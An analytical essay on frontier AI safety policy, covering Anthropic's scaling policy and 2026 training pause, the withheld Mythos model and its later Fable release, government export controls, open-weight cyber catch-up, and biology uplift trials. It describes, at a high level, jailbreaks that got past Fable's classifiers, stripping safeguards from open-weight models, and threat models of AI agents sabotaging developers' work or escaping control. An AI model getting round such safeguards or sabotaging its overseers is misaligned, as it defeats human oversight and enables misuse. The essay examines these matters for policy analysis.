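Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they plan to take when their models reach certain capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. These frameworks distinguish between protecting the weights from unauthorised people and preventing misuse of a deployed model, and they include conditions for halting deployment. A developer has to protect the weights as soon as they are worth stealing, but it doesn't have to prevent misuse until it lets people use the model. In January 2025, METR cited the frameworks of OpenAI and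 Google DeepMind as examples of policies that focused on testing before public deployment.

Anthropic's policy shows how these duties can change. In its first version, from 2023, the company committed to pausing both development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. By October 2024, the policy had one standard for security and another for deployment. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version that took effect that July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), matches precautions to particular threats:

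- If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, the developer should show that neither its products nor stolen weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic plans classifiers, vetted access and security controls.
- If a model could replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons of this kind, the same protections should withstand well-funded teams.
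- If a company relies heavily on AI agents that could sabotage its work, it should monitor or restrict what they do internally. Anthropic expects this threat to arise first inside AI companies.
- If AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, the developer should also guard against its own insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Anthropic notes that internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its products.

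The later items on this list have less and less to do with public release. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly claims that, for some kinds of misaligned behaviour, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside use than from use inside the company.

The stricter standards are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore doubts one of the premises that the decisive slippery-slope argument needs, that abstaining would prevent the harm. The policy leaves the company free to pause anyway, but this is much weaker than a commitment to pause.

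Critics have also found gaps in the middle stages. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that a document Anthropic wrote to supplement its main policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

### Anthropic slows down

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and announced that Anthropic had begun to act on them. The company placed separate restrictions on several of the stages.

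Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest part of training, for its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that pretraining will start in January instead of November. Meanwhile, the company is moving technical staff to security and alignment work and building computing systems that make the weights harder to steal. Smaller-scale research continues, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

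Anthropic also limited the internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances its capabilities before using that model to make future models more capable. Employees can use the new model for security and alignment work as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, with no fixed end date. Amodei wrote that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. A separate six-week delay applies to pretraining, although CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) presents it as a delay to a model's release.

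Each measure addresses a different danger. Better classifiers make it harder for customers to misuse a model, but they don't stop a thief from running the weights without them. The 14-day wait slows the loop in which one model helps build the next, without making a released model any safer.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long two of these measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) reports that the six-week pretraining delay postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because research and development continue while pretraining is on hold.

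The shorter wait causes more delay in the group's model because it applies repeatedly. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay those milestones by about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they measure only delay. Six weeks spent protecting the weights could be worthwhile even if it didn't delay dangerous capabilities at all.

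Outsiders can verify little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work during the 14 days. The post accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay to investors in October, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. Anthropic has also given outside evaluators, including METR, access to its models similar to what employees have, so some independent checking may be possible.

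### Is control over deployment enough?

Amodei thinks the risks of AI depend heavily on how companies build and handle it. For example, Amodei writes that whether people can misuse a system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. If this is right, a company can develop a model with a dangerous capability and still keep the risk of misuse low by controlling who uses it and how. METR partly agrees. It accepts that testing before deployment can prevent many harms from outside users, including the mass spread of knowledge about weapons, and considers such testing necessary but insufficient.

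Lifland thinks the decisive step comes earlier, at development. The main goal should be to prevent anyone from developing AI that threatens human existence until we know with high confidence how to build it safely. Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. Amodei had already argued that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI has great benefits.

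They disagree partly because they have different dangers in mind. Product safeguards can stop a customer from misusing a model, but they cannot contain a model that escapes its developer's control before release.

Suppose a new model would add 10 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, 9 through public misuse and 1 through theft or internal use. Safeguards that prevent 90% of the public misuse would cut the total to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 points. If only 3 points came from public misuse and the other 7 from theft or internal use, the same safeguards would leave 0.3 + 7 = 7.3 points. Most of the risk in the first case depends on deployment decisions, whereas in the second the company has already taken on most of it by training and keeping the model.

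The first case probably fits better for the capability that many uplift trials measure, which is help for people with limited training. They are unlikely to be able to steal weights from a well-defended company, so they will mostly have to use whatever it releases. The second case fits AI that automates research, where the danger begins inside the company. Help for well-funded weapons teams falls in between, because those teams might be able to steal the weights. A thief could also publish the weights, which would give novices the model without any of its safeguards.

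## Does developing a dangerous capability lead to its deployment?

Callies bases his doubts on two examples. In the pharmaceutical industry, only about one compound in nine gets from research to development. South Africa worked on nuclear weapons for a couple of decades, built a functioning bomb, and dismantled it soon afterwards. Callies admits that drugs, bombs and climate engineering differ in significant ways. We also can't infer from these examples how often a company that has trained a dangerous AI model will leave it unused.

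The drug figure covers an earlier step, in which many compounds drop out because they don't work or because a regulator considers them unsafe. A frontier model that has reached its evaluators already works, so it is more like a drug that has done well in trials, which a company would normally sell. Drug companies also need approval before they can sell a drug, whereas American AI developers needed no licence to release a model in mid-2026.

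South Africa's bomb is a better test, because the country had the finished weapon and could have kept it. But a bomb can be useful without exploding, since the threat alone may deter an enemy, whereas an AI company earns back the cost of training mainly by letting people use the model. The United States, by contrast, dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima in 1945, three weeks after its first test explosion. It was at war and had built the bomb to use it, much as companies train most frontier models to sell access to them.

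### How a slope could work

Critics of geoengineering research often mention a slippery slope, but few have studied how one would come about, according to *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* (Tang, 2023). Tang sorts the possible slopes into types and concludes that research on aerosol injection could start a slide towards deployment. He considers short-lived lock-in preferable to unchecked feedback loops.

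McKinnon describes four such feedbacks, adapted from work on how societies get stuck with a technology. All four have rough equivalents in AI.

Her account begins with economies of scale. A research programme is expensive to start, and once it has funding and some results, alternatives find it harder to get money, even if they are better. In AI the big expense is training. Serving one more customer costs far less than training the model did, so release can look profitable even to a manager who follows economists' advice to ignore money already spent. Similarly, in Volokh's example of the gun register, a government that already has a list of gun owners can confiscate guns more cheaply.

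Researchers in an established programme also keep learning, which gives the programme a growing advantage over those that haven't begun. McKinnon adds that at some point researchers can only test aerosol injection by deploying it across the globe, so the research turns into deployment. AI safeguards have a milder form of this problem. A company can pay people to attack its classifiers before release, but it can only learn what millions of users try after release.

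People also get used to a technology once it is deployed. McKinnon mentions the well-documented bias towards the status quo, and imagines children who grow up during a deployment and never miss the bluer skies their parents knew. Customers who have built their work around a powerful model might similarly resist losing it, as would the staff and investors who depend on it and can lobby to keep it.

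The last feedback is rivalry. As more countries run research programmes, each gains more from speeding up its own. McKinnon compares this to the nuclear arms race. AI companies compete for customers as well as technical leadership, so the pressure on them may be stronger.

### What has geoengineering research led to?

The record so far gives the critics little support. Conversable Economist's *Is Geoengineering Research Objectionable?* (2021) discusses an essay by Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, who answer the slippery-slope objection partly with evidence from ocean iron fertilisation. This is a proposal to add iron to the sea so that plankton grow and take up carbon dioxide. Scientists ran about a dozen small experiments from the 1990s onwards. The method came to look less promising and no government adopted it, so research can evidently put people off a technology.

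Scientists' doubts do not always prevent deployment. In 2012, a private venture dumped about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada, despite the doubts of many scientists.

Aerosol injection has made little progress towards deployment either. McKinnon expected a Harvard field experiment within a year or two of writing. Opposition stopped a planned test flight in Sweden in 2021, and Harvard ended the project in 2024 without releasing any particles. A small American company has launched balloons of sulphur dioxide and sold "cooling credits", but nobody has deployed the technology on a scale that would noticeably cool the planet.

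Protesters stopped the Harvard project before it had developed anything a government could deploy, so the project is weak evidence about what happens after an AI capability is developed.

### The release of Mythos

In the best-documented AI case, Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, then released another model of the same class to the public 63 days later.

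| Date in 2026 | Event | Who outside Anthropic had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Widespread internal use of Mythos Preview begins | Few or none |
| 7 April | Anthropic publishes the system card and announces that there will be no general release | Selected partners, for cyber defence |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public for Fable 5, vetted partners for Mythos 5 |
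| 12 June | The US government imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models | Nobody, for either new model |
| 26 June | The government approves a partial return of Mythos 5 | Over 100 US companies and agencies |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 | As before |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | The public for Fable 5, approved partners for Mythos 5 |

Early signs during Mythos Preview's training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before letting employees use it widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the review was meant to check that the model would not damage the company's computer systems. In later tests, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The same skill can help defenders fix software or criminals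 break into it.

In March, Fortune reported a data leak that revealed the model to outsiders. In April, Anthropic started a programme called Project Glasswing, which gave access to organisations that maintain important software on condition that they used the model only for cybersecurity. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

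According to a footnote in the card, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to hold the model back. Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risks were low, and that the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release. It held the model back voluntarily, mainly because of concerns about cyberattacks, so it could reverse the decision without breaking its policy.

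Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which followed on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, classifiers pass the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They do the same with suspected attempts at distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers). In its launch announcement, Anthropic reported that classifiers redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted, at less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

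Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes an order the company received three days after the model's release. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The reason was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the discovery. In the company's tests, several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interfered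 more often with harmless programming work.

The government then relented in stages. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had earlier resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. As part of the settlement, the company offered the government early access to future models.

According to Lawfare, this was the first time a government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. OpenAI faced similar pressure two weeks later. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models initially only to organisations vetted by the federal government. By October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system, although the administration had not published the framework behind it.

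So there is now something like the regulator in Callies's drug example, which can stop or even reverse a release. It works without public rules, so it is hard to predict when it will step in.

### Did Anthropic go back on its warning?

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that in less than three months, Anthropic went from treating existing safeguards as insufficient to selling a public version. This troubles critics because it can suggest that the company's warning lasted only until it had a product ready. The timing adds to that suspicion, since Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the launch, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*.

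Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Nolan that the company was releasing Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its safeguards. In April, Anthropic had already said it hoped to release models like Mythos to all its users once the safeguards were good enough. In the month before Fable 5's launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

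There was also evidence that the safeguards worked. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which paid people for finding faults, without discovering a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour). When nobody tried to get round the classifiers, they stopped Fable from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive cyber tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief testing, and Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find one eventually.

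Some sceptics think Anthropic exaggerated its original warning. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes their argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. If they are right, Anthropic did not slide into a dangerous release in June, because the danger was never as great as the company claimed in April.

Anthropic feared in April that broad access to the model's cyber skills would speed up attacks. Whether this was the outcome it had warned about depends mostly on the safeguards. If the classifiers keep those skills from attackers, the public has received a powerful model without the capability that caused the alarm. If attackers can easily get past the classifiers, they now have the capability that Anthropic withheld in April, after a delay of only two months.

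The release also doesn't seem to fit Walton's definition of a slippery slope, in which people lose the ability to turn back somewhere along the way. Anthropic had planned a general release from the start, and both the company and the government showed that they could interrupt it. In November, Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models. However, the case does show how strongly a company that develops a model is inclined to deploy it.

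Andow's version of the argument is more specifically about whether decision-makers go ahead while serious moral objections remain unanswered. In April the main objection was unanswered, and Anthropic held back from general release although its policy did not require this, which counts against the slippery-slope argument. In June the company went ahead after deciding for itself that it had answered the objection. Outsiders had tested the safeguards, but Anthropic's condition that they be "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse" did not specify which tests they had to pass. A company that wants to release a model will find such a condition easier to meet than a numerical one.

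When Anthropic defended Fable after the government's order, it argued that its safeguards made the risk comparable to that of models already in use across the industry. It also proposed to judge the severity of a jailbreak partly by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Both comparisons make sense for a single decision, because a model adds little danger if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. But each release adds to the existing tools, so if every company compares its next model with models others have already released, the industry could reach a level of risk that no company would have accepted in one step.

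A company could guard against this by also comparing its models with a fixed standard, such as the help novices could get from the internet in 2023. This would show the accumulated change, but not how much of it any one model had caused.

### An earlier case

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive material. It published larger and larger versions over the following months and released the weights of the largest in November. By then, it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

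Others had not waited. In August, two young computer scientists published their own replica of the full-sized model.

GPT-2's delay was almost nine months, compared with 63 days for Mythos. More importantly, OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 after releasing its weights, whereas Anthropic kept the weights of Fable 5 and could withdraw the model within hours, as it had to do in June. GPT-2 was also far weaker than today's models. Its harmless release shows that people can overestimate a danger, but it is little evidence about the danger of a model that can break into computer networks.

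In both cases, the developer later released a capability it had first withheld. But two cases are a small sample, and a biased one, because companies usually announce that they are withholding a model when they intend to do something with it later. If a company trained a dangerous model, decided not to release it and never mentioned it, outsiders would not know to count it.

### How soon did others catch up?

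Even if a developer keeps its own model private, the capability can reach the public because somebody else builds it. Rivals caught up with Mythos Preview quickly by some measures and slowly by others.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. On 30 April, just over three weeks after Anthropic published the system card, the institute announced that GPT-5.5 had completed it in 2 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that defenders were losing their promised head start faster than expected. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 did slightly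 better on the institute's hardest set of shorter tasks, passing 71.4% on average against Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

Anthropic's lead then seemed to grow again. In AISI's next round of tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to conclude much from that difference. But the newer version also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system, which no model had completed before. By the summer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken Mythos 5 on "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

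Models with public weights matter more for misuse because users can remove their safeguards. Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Anthropic had to suspend Fable. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports early tests in which GLM-5.2 was roughly as good as Anthropic's restricted model at finding software flaws. If those results hold, a model with similar ability at this task had public weights 67 days after Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card.

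Finding a flaw is only part of an attack, however. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and Kimi K3, a later open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, reached step 17. NIST, the US standards agency, puts the average for the best American models at 28.5. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model at step 17 has done less than half the work.

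Still, Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts. The government testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it what to do.

AISI has also estimated how far open models generally lag behind closed ones. On its shorter cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. AISI warns that these figures don't predict how soon open models will match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer on the cyber ranges.

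If open models did follow Mythos Preview by four to seven months, one would have matched it between August and November 2026. Kimi K3's results suggest that open models needed longer than the shorter estimate to match it on complete attacks. Either way, withholding a model gives defenders months to prepare, but probably not many years. Those months are still valuable if defenders repair software before attackers can find the same flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes AISI's warning that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

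The delay also depends on what the leading companies do. A rival can distil a model only if it can get answers from it, so general release may help competitors catch up. Anthropic built Fable's classifiers to detect distillation for this reason. A company that justifies a release by saying others will soon have the capability may therefore be helping them get it.

### How likely is each step?

Some deployment of a commercial frontier model looks close to certain. Developers use their models internally soon after training them, and Mythos Preview went into widespread internal use after a one-day review. Public release is less certain but still very likely. Developers need the revenue, they released both GPT-2 and a Mythos-class model after initially holding back, and rivals may deploy the capability if they don't. It seems reasonable to put the chance that the public gets some form of access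 to a new frontier capability within a year or so at over 90%. This is a judgement based on a handful of cases and developers' incentives, since nobody has counted the models that companies shelved.

Callies's counterexamples therefore do little to weaken the first premise of the slippery-slope arguments when the technology is commercial AI. But the objection is usually to harmful deployment, and the premise covers deployment of any kind, including a version of Fable that refuses to help criminals or a version of Mythos that only defenders can use.

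Suppose the chance of some public deployment is 95%, and the chance that such a deployment leads to a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then between about 0.1% and 4.8%. Proving that development always leads to deployment would raise the 95% to 100%, but this would hardly change the range, because almost all the uncertainty is about whether deployment leads to catastrophe.

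Whether to develop the model also depends on what others would do. If a rival would release a similar model four months later anyway, abstaining mostly changes when the capability arrives and who controls it first. That could make things better or worse, depending on how careful the rival is and what defenders do with the extra time.

Very little evidence bears directly on the second step. On 12 June, Anthropic reported that nobody had told it of a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result. The model had been available for three days, and a successful attacker would have had no reason to report anything. A longer period without reports of harm would be better evidence about everyday misuse, but not much better evidence about rare disasters. A model with a 2% annual risk of catastrophe would have about a 99% chance of getting through its first six months without one, and its record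 would then look the same as that of a model with no risk.

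## What have uplift evaluations found, and what did their authors withhold?

Disasters are too rare to count, so evaluators instead test whether a model makes people better at dangerous work. They have found large gains when novices answer biology questions and clear gains when trained scientists write plans, but little or no gain when novices work in a real laboratory. The laboratory trial used models from 2025, and researchers who later studied the participants' conversations think newer models could help more.

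### The first trials

In early 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a trial that found no significant uplift. Both tested models far weaker than today's.

RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which 36 people, working in small teams, planned an attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models. Plans written with one model scored slightly worse than the internet-only plans, and plans written with the other scored slightly better. RAND identified the models only as A and B. Both had their usual safeguards, and some participants struggled to get past refusals.

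OpenAI avoided some of this problem in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) by supplying a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, though the experts' larger gain may suggest that people who already know the subject get more out of a model. OpenAI published the average gains but not the participants' answers.

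Gopal and colleagues argued against releasing model weights in an earlier study, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). It showed that anyone can cheaply strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, after which the model will help with requests the original refuses. The study had no internet-only group, so it showed what information a modified model would provide but not how much better people did with it than with the internet alone. The paper states a policy on information hazards, and its main finding could itself be an attention hazard.

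### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan leaves out the hands-on part of biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* included it, but with only about ten participants. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, then ran a much bigger trial, which its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes as the largest and longest of its kind.

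*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted five harmless tasks that together simulate the work of making a virus. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

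Nobody taught the participants any biology. They received a goal for each task and had to work out the rest, including which materials to request from a list that contained irrelevant ones. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. The organisers blocked AI tools, email and messaging on the internet group's devices, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

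The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

The interval is so wide because very few participants completed the core tasks. The team had assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would do so. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27% for the same two groups. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

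The other results mostly favour the models. In the cell-culture task, which involves keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The model group also finished this task about six days sooner. The team divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

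Reports of the trial often quote a 1.42-fold improvement. This figure comes from an unplanned analysis, which the team added because so few people had finished. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people, then used it to predict success on another task of the same general kind. They estimated that people with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32.

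The upper end of that interval is probably the most useful part. If the statistical model is sound, AI models from mid-2025 did not triple a novice's chance of completing a typical task. That would be reassuring about those models and users, but Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case, since people may get better at using AI and developers may add tools that make it more helpful.

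Active Site's paper gives the pass mark for each task, and the analysis plan and code are public. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The Frontier Model Forum and another of the study's funders each had a representative on that board. The list of public materials does not include the participants' conversations with the models.

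This openness was easier to defend because the team chose harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so no participant ever connected them into a working process. These precautions also limit the trial's findings, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps, and a model might help more or less with those than with the tasks tested.

### Wrong advice that looked like clumsiness

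By 2025, AI models were beating experts on biology benchmarks, so it was surprising that they helped novices so little in the laboratory. One explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. If this was the main obstacle, even a much better model might not help a novice much.

One of the core tasks seemed to support this explanation. Participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method on a computer before doing the laboratory work. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 succeeded at the task, so 44 had apparently known what to use but failed in the laboratory.

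In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, published a different account in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026). They studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, and found that many participants had requested several items, only some of which were right, and had then used the wrong ones.

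The reanalysis therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong materials, including the four the original analysis had already counted as wrong. Another four chose the right materials but the wrong method. This left 29 people with a plan that could have worked, down from 56 in the original analysis.

Twelve of the 56 people succeeded at the bench, or 21%, but the rate was 41% among the 29 who had a workable plan. Hands-on skill was still an obstacle, since 17 people with a workable plan failed. But 31 people had gone wrong before their skill could make the difference, at a stage where the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those 31 might have failed at the bench even with a good plan.

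None of this changes the comparison between the two groups, which showed no significant uplift on the trial's main measure. But it does affect how far we can apply the result to later models. A better chatbot cannot easily improve someone's manual skill, but it can give better advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several of the serious mistakes the 2025 models made and handle poorly written questions better. A new trial could therefore find more uplift even if the novices were just as clumsy.

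Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often gave wrong answers on this task. Final completion of this task was also the only step at which the internet group did better. But their coding didn't show how many people had followed a bad plan, and other researchers found the mistake only because they could study the notebooks and transcripts. Those researchers had some connection to the original trial, since staff from both SecureBio and RAND had helped with it. Sharing the records with a small group, rather than publishing them, was enough to correct the explanation.

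### Novices answering questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found far more uplift with models of about the same age. Novices answered difficult biology questions and worked on longer computer-based problems, spending up to 13 hours on the most demanding. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

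The study used eight benchmarks and 57 people. Ten participants without scientific backgrounds answered most of the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long task, either with or without AI. Because much of the evidence comes from a few people who each answered many questions, it is weaker evidence about novices in general than the same number of answers from more people would be.

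On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices using AI beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. The AI models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, which suggests that people overruled good answers or didn't know how to ask for them.

The interval for this study starts at 2.63, almost exactly where the interval for the laboratory trial ends. The two results do not conflict, because Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers while Active Site counted completed laboratory work. A novice who has the right answer may still be unable to do the laboratory work. For someone with good laboratory skills who lacks specialist knowledge, the gain in correct answers may be the more relevant result.

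Readers also need the baseline score to interpret the ratio, and that score could be very low here. Several of the benchmarks require a person to pick out every correct statement in a list, so someone without help can easily score close to zero.

Zhang and colleagues describe their methods in detail, but some of the benchmarks are private. Privacy keeps dangerous questions away from attackers, but it also prevents participants from looking up the answers, so a question may be withheld even if it isn't dangerous. A few people found questions from two public benchmarks online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those benchmarks early.

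Unlike Active Site, this team did not ensure that the models ran without safeguards, but 89.6% of participants still reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse.

### Trained scientists with Mythos Preview

Anthropic has reported uplift from several generations of its models. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced stricter protections, explaining that it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's trials had found notable uplift, but that earlier uplift studies had few participants, sometimes only eight to ten.

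The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a somewhat larger trial with more highly trained people. Biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult, already published piece of virology. Twelve used Mythos Preview without safeguards, ten used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and six had only the internet.

Graders scored the protocols out of 96 and checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic writes that the Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than the internet-only group. Their average scores were reportedly 0.64 and 0.37 of the maximum, but neither figure appears in the card's written results.

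If those scores are right, the model raised the average by about 70%. Yet no participant wrote a complete protocol, and the best protocol still had two critical failures. A protocol can score many marks and still be useless, because it earns marks for each correct part but works only if every critical part is right. A series of modest improvements could therefore suddenly start to produce working protocols. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat an average below 1.8 critical failures as notable, and the average with Mythos Preview was still well above that.

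The model also wrote five protocols without a human partner, and these averaged 4.0 critical failures. As in the benchmark study, the people seem to have added little to what the model could do alone. With so few protocols, the difference between 4.0 and 4.3 is too small to show that the people made the results worse.

In a second exercise, ten biologists used the model to develop plans for causing a catastrophe. Outside experts judged that no plan was both highly dependent on the model's help and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial, but the card doesn't describe a control group that worked without the model. The graders compared the plans with those made using earlier models. That comparison can show whether a new model helps more than an old one, but not how much either helps beyond what people can already find on the internet.

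Anthropic could not say confidently whether the model would significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, so it applied the protections meant for models that give such help. But it concluded that the model did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, because experts found the model good at combining published research but poor at judging which new ideas would work.

The second conclusion depended on how Anthropic read its threshold. The policy referred to models that could "significantly help" certain threat actors, and Anthropic conceded that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models. It thought this reading missed the danger the policy was about and said it would probably revise the wording. In the later version, the threshold is whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. The Next Web's *Anthropic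 ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, according to Anthropic's risk report, its models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors without meeting the new threshold.

The new wording may well describe the danger better. But a reader who sees only "threshold not crossed" in two successive reports could wrongly assume both used the same test.

Anthropic published the size of the groups, the time they had, the structure of the marking scheme and the result it would have considered notable. It did not publish the protocols or the 18 critical failures. There is a good reason to withhold the failures, because a list of the errors that make a dangerous procedure fail would help someone trying to make it work. That reason doesn't apply to the control group's average score.

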